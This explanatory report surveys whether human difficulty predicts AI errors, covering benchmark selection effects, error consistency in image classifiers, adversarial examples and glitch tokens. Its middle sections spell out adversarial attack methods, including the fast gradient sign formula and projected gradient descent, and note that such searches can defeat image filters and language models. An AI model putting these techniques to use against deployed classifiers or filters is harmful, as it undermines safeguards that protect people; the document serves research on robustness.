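### How choosing the prompts affects the correlation

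Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose prompts to expose blind spots, and say that only the order of the categories can be compared between people and models. Even that order may partly result from how they chose the prompts.

| Prompt | People right | Model right | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, simple | 98% | 100% | No, the model never fails |
| Arithmetic, medium | 90% | 100% | No, the model never fails |
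| Arithmetic, fiddly | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| Counting, simple | 98% | 85% | Yes |
| Counting, medium | 90% | 75% | Yes |
| Counting, fiddly | 80% | 65% | Yes |

Before selection, people find arithmetic and counting equally hard, averaging 89% on each. Within each subject, the model does at least as well on the prompts that people find easiest as on the others. An author who needs prompts that the model sometimes fails can use any of the counting prompts but only the hardest arithmetic prompts. In the resulting set, people do better on counting (an average of 89%, versus 80% on arithmetic), while the model does better on arithmetic (95%, versus 75% on counting). This opposite ordering results only from how the prompts were selected.

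A similar effect may have lowered the raters' scores on mathematics and logic, where an author had to work harder to make a model fail. The effect could be small, since the five models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weak model that fails many simple prompts. The human accuracy also covers all 315 candidate seeds, while the model accuracy covers only the 136 that survived.

The comparison of unanimous and near-unanimous seeds has a different weakness. The team had already removed everything that people found hard, so the remaining seeds varied little in difficulty for people. Four raters are also too few to detect such small differences. If 95% of people can solve a prompt, there is still a 17% chance that exactly one of four raters will miss it. The two groups of seeds probably differed very little in how hard people find them, so the four-point gap in the models' accuracy shouldn't be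 taken to mean that models do worse on what people find easiest.

Current models fail on prompts that nearly everyone can solve, and the way the prompts were selected doesn't weaken that finding. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the team had finished writing prompts, so the team couldn't have written prompts to defeat those 16. But it did use answers from evaluated models when it audited the prompts and chose which variant to drop from each family. Unless the audit had flagged a variant, the team dropped one that models usually got right, which may have made the final set somewhat harder for them.

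### Word puzzles and picture puzzles

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses 58 consecutive puzzles from Spelling Bee, a daily word game in the New York Times. The newspaper makes the puzzles without regard to what language models can do, and using consecutive ones avoided choosing them by their results. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the player has to find words of at least four letters that use only those letters and include a particular one. The newspaper reports how many of 10,000 solvers found each word, which is a far better measure of human difficulty than the judgments of four raters.

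The models were more likely to leave out words that more people missed. The rank correlations were between 0.28, for some models in the open Qwen3 family, and 0.42, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Squaring these correlations shows that human difficulty accounted for only 8% to 18% of the variation in the models' difficulty rankings.

About 83% of people found the word "loll" in the three puzzles where it appeared, but 98% of the models' answers omitted it. "Data" and "papa" showed a similar pattern. Tuck and Verma suspect that the models avoid unusual runs of letters even in common words, but they did not test this explanation. How text is divided into tokens may also affect spelling, but within the Qwen3 family, the number of tokens in a word had no predictive value beyond that of the word's length.

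The 98% is less striking given the models' overall results. Of the 39 combinations of model and settings, 30 used Qwen3 models, and the best of those found only 23% of the words in a puzzle, so most words were missing from most lists. GPT-5-mini, the strongest model in the study, found 68%. People could consult hints, including a grid of the remaining words by first letter and length, so some may have found "loll" with help.

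Picture puzzles produced a much larger gap between humans and models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 puzzles of 17 kinds. In one kind, the viewer follows a tangled rope and lists the labelled points along it. In another, the viewer counts the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. A program generated the puzzles, and an image model made them look realistic. The researchers did not filter out puzzles that models could solve, but they designed all 17 kinds to require looking at the picture repeatedly.

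Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per puzzle. The best model without tools, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and solved no puzzles in 11 of the 17 kinds. Those scores are from July 2026, and newer models would probably do better. GPT-5.5 answered 84.5% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8%, but GPT-5.5 was at a disadvantage because it was one of the five models that had to fail on the seeds.

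People got nearly everything in ActiveVision right, so their accuracy varies too little to predict the models' errors. ActiveVision does show that a model can fail most of a class of tasks that people find easy, and that human scores alone would not have predicted this failure.

### Error consistency in image classifiers

Image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture, allow a finer comparison, because researchers can check whether a person and a network get the same pictures wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ), and named the result error consistency:

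κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each get 90 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 81 pictures and both wrong on about one, so chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 84%, they share two errors instead of the one expected by chance, and κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that knowing one observer's errors doesn't help to predict the other's.

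People and networks both get about 96% of ordinary photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare. Geirhos and colleagues therefore concentrated on altered pictures, including line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Sixteen standard networks classified the same pictures.

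On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was no higher between a person and CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system, at 0.066. κ between the two networks was 0.711. Another network's errors are therefore a much better predictor than a person's of which of these pictures a network will get wrong.

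Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) made these numbers easier to interpret in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They proved that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. When their accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. For a person and a network with those accuracies, κ can't exceed 0.56, even if the network succeeds only on pictures that the person also got right. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low consistency between people and networks partly to such differences in accuracy.

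Klein and colleagues also found that κ is a noisy measure. In their simulations, even 400 pictures left an uncertainty interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap earlier work had found between people and machines. They then reanalysed a later comparison of 52 networks with human observers. The general difference between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between networks could have been due to chance. A ranking of networks by how human their errors look is therefore of little use without an estimate of its uncertainty.

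The gap also appears in newer models. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of vision models on images unlike their training data, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. These are mostly higher than those from 2020, but the images and accuracies differ, so the increase isn't enough to conclude that networks have become more like people.

### How long people need to look

Most people can recognise a chair in an ordinary photograph if they have enough time, so error rates are a poor measure of how hard such photographs are. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) instead measured how long people needed to see a photograph to recognise the object in it. They showed 4,771 photographs of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed each with a pattern that interrupted further processing, and asked people to pick the object from 50 names. They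 defined a photograph's difficulty as the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers chose correctly.

Networks made more errors on the photographs that people needed longer to recognise. These photographs often had poor lighting, partly hidden objects or unusual examples of the object. Networks trained on both images and text performed best on them. So how hard people find an image predicts the errors of image classifiers to some extent, even though κ is low. Both can hold because κ compares right and wrong answers picture by picture, including each observer's individual mistakes, while viewing time combines many people's responses into a graded score.

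Half of the photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection from the web, and half from ObjectNet, for which people photographed objects in their own homes. Mayo and colleagues found that the two collections were about equally hard for people, but ObjectNet is harder for networks. Viewing time could help someone predict which photographs within a collection a network would get wrong, but not that the network would do worse on ObjectNet. The researchers cropped every picture closely around the object, so the results don't cover ordinary, cluttered scenes.

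### Whether the comparisons are fair

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has objected that people and machines may perform differently without differing in competence, because researchers often give them the same task under different conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites this objection alongside related work by Hu and Frank, who showed that task demands unrelated to the ability being tested can hide what a model can do.

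The objection applies to several of these studies, though not always in the same direction. The people in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), 24 people saw objects for 40 or 150 milliseconds. When they later saw the same pictures with no time limit, they took two seconds on average and found the task very easy. Spelling Bee solvers had hints that the models lacked. In ActiveVision, people could move their eyes over the picture as often as they liked, while the network converted it once into a fixed series of tokens.

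Zhang and colleagues tested this objection by giving three models a workspace in which they could crop and enlarge the picture and write programs to analyse it. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, so much of its original failure did come from the test conditions. It still scored far below the people, and took about 14 minutes per puzzle. In one maze, a model's program classified a shadowed hedge as a path. The model then drew the route, which ran through the hedge, and accepted it.

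The objection also matters less here than in psychology. A psychologist who wants to know whether a network sees as people do has to separate its ability from the conditions of the test. But someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know how often the version they use will be wrong, and a wrong count matters to them even if it was caused by the way the picture was encoded. A fair test for them matches actual use, including any tools the model has. The scores without tools overstate the risk for people whose chatbot can run programs.

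The conditions under which people are tested determine what counts as "easy". A picture that people misidentify after seeing it for 200 milliseconds may look easy to a user who can study it. Researchers' sense of what is easy can also mislead them when they interpret the results. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a case study of how this bias arises.

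### Within a task, across tasks and on the easiest items

These results are compatible because human difficulty can predict model difficulty to varying degrees. Within a single task, it is usually of some use. Longer anagrams, sums with more carries and half-hidden objects are harder for people and tend to be harder for models as well, because they require more steps or provide less information. The correlations are high in Zhou and colleagues' study and modest for Spelling Bee, while Dreyfuss and Raux found almost no relationship for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics.

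Human judgments of difficulty are less dependable across tasks than within one. Long sums are harder than short ones for both people and models, but this doesn't show whether a model will be better at sums or at counting mugs in a picture. That depends on the model's training, the form of the input and how much reasoning the model does. Success on hard logic problems is therefore little reason to trust a model with a picture question that people find easy.

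Neither kind of correlation can establish that a model is safe on the easiest items. That requires testing the model on many easy items, drawn at random from those people will actually use, and finding very few failures. Zhou and colleagues divided their addition problems into 30 difficulty levels of about 105 sums each. If a model had answered all 105 of the easiest sums correctly, its true failure rate on such sums could still have been nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 easy sums with no errors.

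## Adversarial examples: failures beside inputs people find easy

A model can pass thousands of randomly drawn easy inputs and still fail on inputs that look the same as the ones it passed. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an image classifier names the object in a photograph correctly, but gives a confident wrong answer after a change too faint for people to notice. People find the two photographs equally easy, so how hard people find them can't predict that the model will fail on only one.

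### The first adversarial images

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used an algorithm to search for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label to x + r. The search succeeded for every image and every network they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled altered photographs of various things as ostriches.

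Their experiment with handwritten digits is the most direct comparison with human difficulty, and the network did better on digits people could hardly read than on digits they could read easily. When random noise made some digits almost unreadable to people, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none correctly when other digits were given an adversarial change about a sixteenth as strong, which left them perfectly readable. The 0% is unsurprising because the algorithm that produced the adversarial changes had searched for ones that would cause errors.

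Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that the algorithm hadn't used in its search, including networks trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. Its rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. Because the digits transfer, some of these weaknesses aren't accidents of one network's training.

### Using the gradient to change an image

The original search was slow. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described a method that needs only one calculation, almost the same as the one used to train a network.

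During training, a program computes the loss, L, which is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. It then computes how fast L would change if each weight rose slightly. This list of rates is a gradient, and the program uses it to adjust the weights so that L falls.

Someone who has a copy of the network can instead leave the weights alone and calculate how fast L would change if each pixel value rose slightly. A positive rate means that raising the value makes the network more wrong, and a negative rate means that lowering it does. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), in whichever direction raises the loss:

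x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered one, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function turns each rate into +1 or −1. If the rate is +0.4 for one value and −0.002 for another, the first value rises by ε and the second falls by ε. The method ignores the size of the rates because the limit applies to each value separately, so changing every value by the full ε raises the loss the most, at least while the loss is roughly linear.

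This method made a network classify a panda as a gibbon, using an ε close to the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps. They recalculate the gradient after each step and pull back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original.

### Many small changes and one large effect

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "panda" if the total score is above zero. To lower the score as much as possible, an attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. The score then falls by

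ε × number of inputs × mean absolute weight

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and a linear classifier's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001. Shifting every value by ε = 8/255 in the direction that lowers the "panda" score then reduces that score by 8/255 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 4.7. Each shift is only 8 of the 255 steps between the minimum and maximum, which is hard to see in a photograph. Yet if the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic formula, a fall from 3 to −1.7 takes the probability of "panda" from 95% to 15%.

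Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, since about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. If every weight is 0.001 in size, choosing the direction of each change at random would typically shift the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast in real networks. One of their digit classifiers got 89.4% of adversarial digits wrong. Adding random noise during training left the error rate between 86% and 91%, while training on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, reduced it to 17.9%.

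Neural networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes a network close to linear around any one photograph. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim by tracing a network's output along the path from a photograph to its adversarial version. The path crossed many linear pieces, usually more than a path in a random direction did. The claim is therefore false as stated, but small changes can still add up in a nonlinear network if most of them push the output the same way.

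The number of input values doesn't explain this sensitivity by itself either. If a picture had four times as many values but the weights were a quarter of the size, the shift in the score would be the same. A full explanation has to account for why training leaves a network so sensitive to these directions.

### Distances in high-dimensional space

Another explanation is geometric. If all possible pictures were points on an ordinary globe and a classifier got 1% of them wrong, those errors could all sit in a cap around the north pole, far from most other points. But on a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies very close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Wherever the errors are, at least half of all points lie within about 0.6% of the sphere's radius (2.33/√150,528) of an error. A classifier could therefore be right 99% of the time and still have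 an error close to most of the inputs it gets right.

Photographs don't spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats theorems that assume an even spread as a warning that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises later results that depend on how widely each class of picture spreads. If the classes spread broadly through the space of possible images, most inputs are a small change away from one with a different label, even for a perfect classifier. Adversarial examples are avoidable only if each class occupies a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Photographs may well satisfy this condition, since almost every random choice of pixel values looks like television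 static.

The classes that a network learns are much larger. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started with random static and followed the gradient until a network classified the image as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times. The resulting images had 3,072 values each and varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of one kind of object varied in only 10 to 20. Nearly all of the images classified as cats still looked like static. A region with so many dimensions passes close to almost every picture, including pictures of dogs.

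Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional regions, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted. Even in the most robust network, the regions had about 250 dimensions. The correlation is good evidence that robustness and lower dimension occur together, but adversarial training might produce both, so it doesn't establish that reducing the regions' dimension would make a network robust.

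### Cues that people can't see

Neither explanation covers what the faint changes consist of. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often carry real information about the label.

A feature here is any quantity f(x) that a classifier could calculate from a picture, such as how furry the subject looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. A useful but non-robust feature helps on ordinary photographs, but a small change can make it point the wrong way. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

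To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They reassigned the labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "frog", then altered each picture just enough for an ordinary network to classify it under the new label. To a person, each picture still clearly showed the original animal or vehicle, so the labels looked wrong.

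The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on normal pictures with the right labels. It got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original collection. Everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to a wrong label, so a network that had learned only from visible cues would have labeled normal pictures of dogs as frogs and scored close to zero. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures of frogs. When the researchers chose the new labels at random instead of by a fixed rule, the score was 63.3%.

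People judge how hard a picture is from what they can see in it. A sharp photograph of a dog seems easy because its ears and outline are clear. But a neural network may also depend on a faint pattern that a small change can reverse, and people can't tell from the ears and outline whether someone has reversed it. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon" because people decide which changes count as meaningless. The network uses the faint pattern as it uses any other cue that predicts the label.

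### Objections to the mislabelled-image experiment

One objection is that visible cues might have leaked into the altered pictures. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this by training a simple classifier on robust features alone. With the randomly labelled pictures, it classified 23.5% of normal pictures correctly, so visible cues explain part of that result. With the fixed rule, it got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't seem to explain the 43.7%.

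The new network might also have copied the old one, since the old one's mistakes had determined the changes. In a reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs. They added that such copying is possible only if the changes contain useful features, which was their claim.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the changes behind some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others still gave the right label. The altered pictures fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas pictures from a standard attack fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then trained a network on the altered pictures with shifted labels.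 It labeled only 2.5% of normal pictures correctly but gave 75.9% of them the shifted label for their class. It had learned to recognize the real classes under the wrong names, so the faint changes had not taught it what the labels normally mean. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that they had never claimed that useful features cause every adversarial example. The kind Nakkiran found is even harder to anticipate than the kind that relies on useful features, because it depends on the quirks of a single trained network.

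In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether non-robust features are "useful". They trained networks in several ways on pictures that contained only non-robust features. On one collection, a network that learned from labels kept 65% of its normal accuracy, while a network that learned by comparing altered copies of unlabelled pictures kept only 7%. They conclude that non-robust features work for one way of training and are closer to shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. This narrows the original claim, but most of the classifiers in these experiments learned from labels.

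Researchers still don't agree on a cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In small artificial models, they found that changing either the overlap or the robustness changed the other. For a standard image network, they report only that making it more robust affected the overlap. These explanations can all be partly true. The fixed-rule experiment is the most relevant to human intuitions about difficulty because it shows that, whatever the cause, a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from cues that people don't notice.

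### How the same changes affect people

People are somewhat sensitive to those cues. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 38 people saw pictures for about 65 milliseconds each and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some pictures contained changes designed to make ten networks choose the wrong label. The networks had an added blurring stage to imitate the eye, and the changes could shift each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255. People could notice changes of this size but could still recognise the animal when they had time. For comparison, other pictures contained the same changes flipped upside down, so they were equally strong but no longer matched the picture.

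The adversarial changes influenced people's choices. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the adversarial changes than with the flipped ones. Some of that difference may have arisen because the adversarial changes covered up useful parts of the picture, since people also made slightly more errors with them when there was no time limit (13.5% against 8.9%).

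Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much fainter changes and let people look for as long as they liked. They made two versions of one photograph, for example of an omelette, altering one to make networks more likely to label it a cat and the other to make them more likely to label it a truck. Then they asked people which version looked more like a cat. The versions differed only in these changes, so any consistent preference had to come from them. With changes of only 2 steps out of 255, people picked the version altered towards the category they were asked about 52% of the time. With 389 participants, the difference from 50% was too consistent to be explained by chance. A network not used to make the changes picked that version 85.3% of the time.

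This preference qualifies the claim that only machines respond to such cues, but at two points above chance it is too weak to serve as a warning. People also made few errors when naming what a single altered picture showed, even when the changes were eight times as large. The changes affected their choices without making the pictures any harder to recognize.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested whether people can predict how a network will label adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had labelled a picture and asked them to work out which label it had given. Over eight experiments with five sets of adversarial images, people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a far better guide to machine errors than researchers had assumed.

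That conclusion probably goes too far. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Some of it came from educated guesses based on colour and the few labels available. When they controlled for such factors in five new experiments, agreement dropped to near chance. Many of the pictures in the original study were also visibly strange, such as patches of static or collages of shapes. Above all, Zhou and Firestone asked people which label the machine had assigned, not whether it would misclassify a picture. Someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier has to predict whether it will fail on a photograph that looks normal, and being able to guess afterwards which wrong label it gave doesn't help with that.

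### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the network on more of them. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts how a standard set of attacks, applied to more than 50 networks with defences, showed that the robustness claimed for most of them was more than ten percentage points too high.

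Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary network that had a normal accuracy of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of zero against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255. One of the most robust networks in their study reached a robust accuracy of 71.1%. Larger photographs with a thousand possible labels are harder. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four adversarially trained networks, tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 4 steps out of 255.

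| Network | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even for Swin-L, the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one on about one photograph in six. Reznik and colleagues chose networks with high robust accuracy, but the public leaderboard they consulted dates from February 2025, so better ones may exist now. All four networks also do worse on unaltered photographs than the best ordinary classifiers. Two ordinary classifiers that Veerabadran and colleagues used were over 86% accurate on ImageNet. The theory of non-robust features predicts this loss, since adversarial training discourages the use of cues that help on normal photographs.

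Training a network to withstand small changes to its inputs doesn't necessarily make it classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of their robust networks confidently disagreed, such as one choosing "lion" and the other "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the same two labels. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time. Each network's choices matched people's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network.

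The average of 50% was built in, because the two networks always chose opposite labels, so anyone who agreed with one disagreed with the other. The result is still informative because no network did better than the rest. If one of the four had classified the pictures as people do, it would have matched people's choices about 86% of the time, and the others would have scored lower. A fairer measure of the general gap between networks and people comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. These agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher robust accuracy agreed with people no more often than the others did.

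Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, have the same weakness. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that noise too faint for people to see makes such models much worse at describing pictures and answering questions about them. Many of these models contain CLIP, which matches images with text, or a similar network. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP's classes are as over-inclusive as those of an ordinary classifier. The set of images it confidently matched with a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the set it matched with "a photo of a bedroom".

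Adversarial training helps these models too, but *T-VSS* (2026) notes that it usually requires labelled data and expensive retraining of a very large network. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, add that it often fails against kinds of attack not used in training. Their method leaves the model unchanged. It rephrases the question, breaks it into parts and combines the answers, which made several models more robust. This work doesn't give a single robust accuracy for vision-language models comparable to the figures for classifiers, because the result would depend on the task, the permitted changes and whether the attacker has the model's weights, which companies usually keep private for commercial chatbots.

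### How often users meet such failures

A robust accuracy of 62.3% is a worst-case measure based on failures found by search, so it doesn't mean that a classifier will get 37.7% of its users' photographs wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image is very unlikely to hit. Random noise typically shifted the linear classifier's score by 0.012, so it would have to be about 250 times as effective as usual to bring a score of 3 down to zero. Accidental noise from a cheap camera sensor won't do that. Photographs from real use do cause errors, for instance through bad lighting or partly hidden objects, but those conditions often make a picture harder for people as well.

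Adversarial examples are chosen because a model fails on them, so they can't show how well a model's errors in general can be predicted from how hard people find an input. If a tester mixed them with ordinary photographs, the result would depend on how many the tester added.

In practice, the risk from adversarial examples depends on whether anyone has a reason to search for them. Someone sorting holiday photographs will probably never meet one. But a company that uses a classifier to block forbidden images has users who want it to fail, and keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect it, because adversarial examples found on one network can also fool another. Similar searches have exposed weaknesses in Go-playing programs and language models. When people search for failures, they adapt their inputs to the classifier, so a failure rate measured on last year's photographs may be far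 too low. A better estimate would need records of what people submitted, including the attempts the classifier missed.

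## Glitch tokens: failures on single vocabulary entries

A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list, usually of about 30,000 to 260,000 tokens, so a tester can try every token, whereas testing an image classifier on every possible picture is impossible. Some tokens are glitch tokens, which make the model behave abnormally. For example, the model may be unable to repeat one when asked, even though it copies ordinary text without trouble. A glitch token looks to a person like any other name or word fragment, so people can't tell from its appearance that the model will fail.

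### How a string gets its own token

Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to choose the tokens, starts with single characters or the bytes that store them. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a collection of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Suppose a tiny collection contains "gold" five times, "old" four times and "golf" three times.

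| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + l | 12 | ol |
| 2 | ol + d | 9 | old |
| 3 | g + old | 5 | gold |

After these merges, "gold" is one token and "golf" is three (g, ol and f). The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, applies the same merges in the same order to any new text.

The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random. Training adjusts the embedding whenever the token occurs in the training text, until it carries information about how people use the token. But developers often build the tokenizer from a different, smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the tokenizer's collection but nearly absent from the model's gets its own token but almost no training. Its embedding stays near its starting point or shrinks towards zero, so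 it carries almost no information about the string.

Merging also leaves fragments behind. In the example, "ol" was the most frequent pair at first, but once "old" and "gold" have their own tokens, the token "ol" is used only in "golf". If the model's training text never contains the word "golf", "ol" gets no training.

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how Rumbelow and Watkins found the best-known glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), by accident in January 2023. They were sorting the token embeddings of two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, into clusters. Most clusters grouped related words, but the tokens nearest the clusters' centres were often the same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " attRot" and "EStreamFrame". These strings lay close to the centre of the whole set of embeddings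 in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2, so position alone does not reliably identify a glitch token.

Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't find out what the strings were, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions sometimes replied "You said 'slaught'" when asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", and it responded to other glitch tokens with evasions or insults.

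" SolidGoldMagikarp" appears to be the username of someone who posted in a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per post. The most active members posted tens of thousands of times, often enough for their names to become tokens. If developers then filtered out posts that contained only a number, those names would have rarely appeared in the training text. Outsiders inferred this explanation, but it fits Land and Bartolo's later finding that many poorly trained tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are usernames or parts of them.

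Rumbelow and Watkins also compared 85 glitch tokens with ordinary words and with random strings of letters and digits. They showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then asked it to copy a fourth string.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
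| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

A person would find a random string at least as hard to copy as a username. GPT-J copied the random strings easily, probably because the tokenizer broke them into short pieces that are common in training text. Rumbelow and Watkins chose the 85 tokens because they were odd, so the low scores don't apply to rare tokens in general.

They then tested all 50,257 tokens on the GPT-3 model and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that it had failed to repeat. ChatGPT also failed on 374 of these, which they divided into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused ones were mostly fragments that seldom stand alone, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". Any count of glitch tokens depends heavily on whether it includes such fragments.

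### Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a faster method that works on any model with public weights. It targets under-trained tokens, which occurred rarely or never in the training text.

Land and Bartolo first set aside tokens that stand for only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from any text. They then rank the rest using the model's weights. Many models use separate embeddings for reading a token and for predicting it. For these models, they rank tokens by the length of the reading embedding, which tends to be short for an unused token because training either leaves it at its small starting value or shrinks it.

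Other models use the same embedding for both jobs. Every training step then affects every token, because training also lowers the probability of tokens that are not the right next one. This pushes all the unused tokens in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens that they know are unused to get a reference vector u, and calculate how far each embedding e points away from it:

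distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

The distance is 0 when e and u point the same way, so a small value suggests that the token is under-trained.

Finally, they take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and give the model repetitive prompts in which a normal token would be very likely to come next. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

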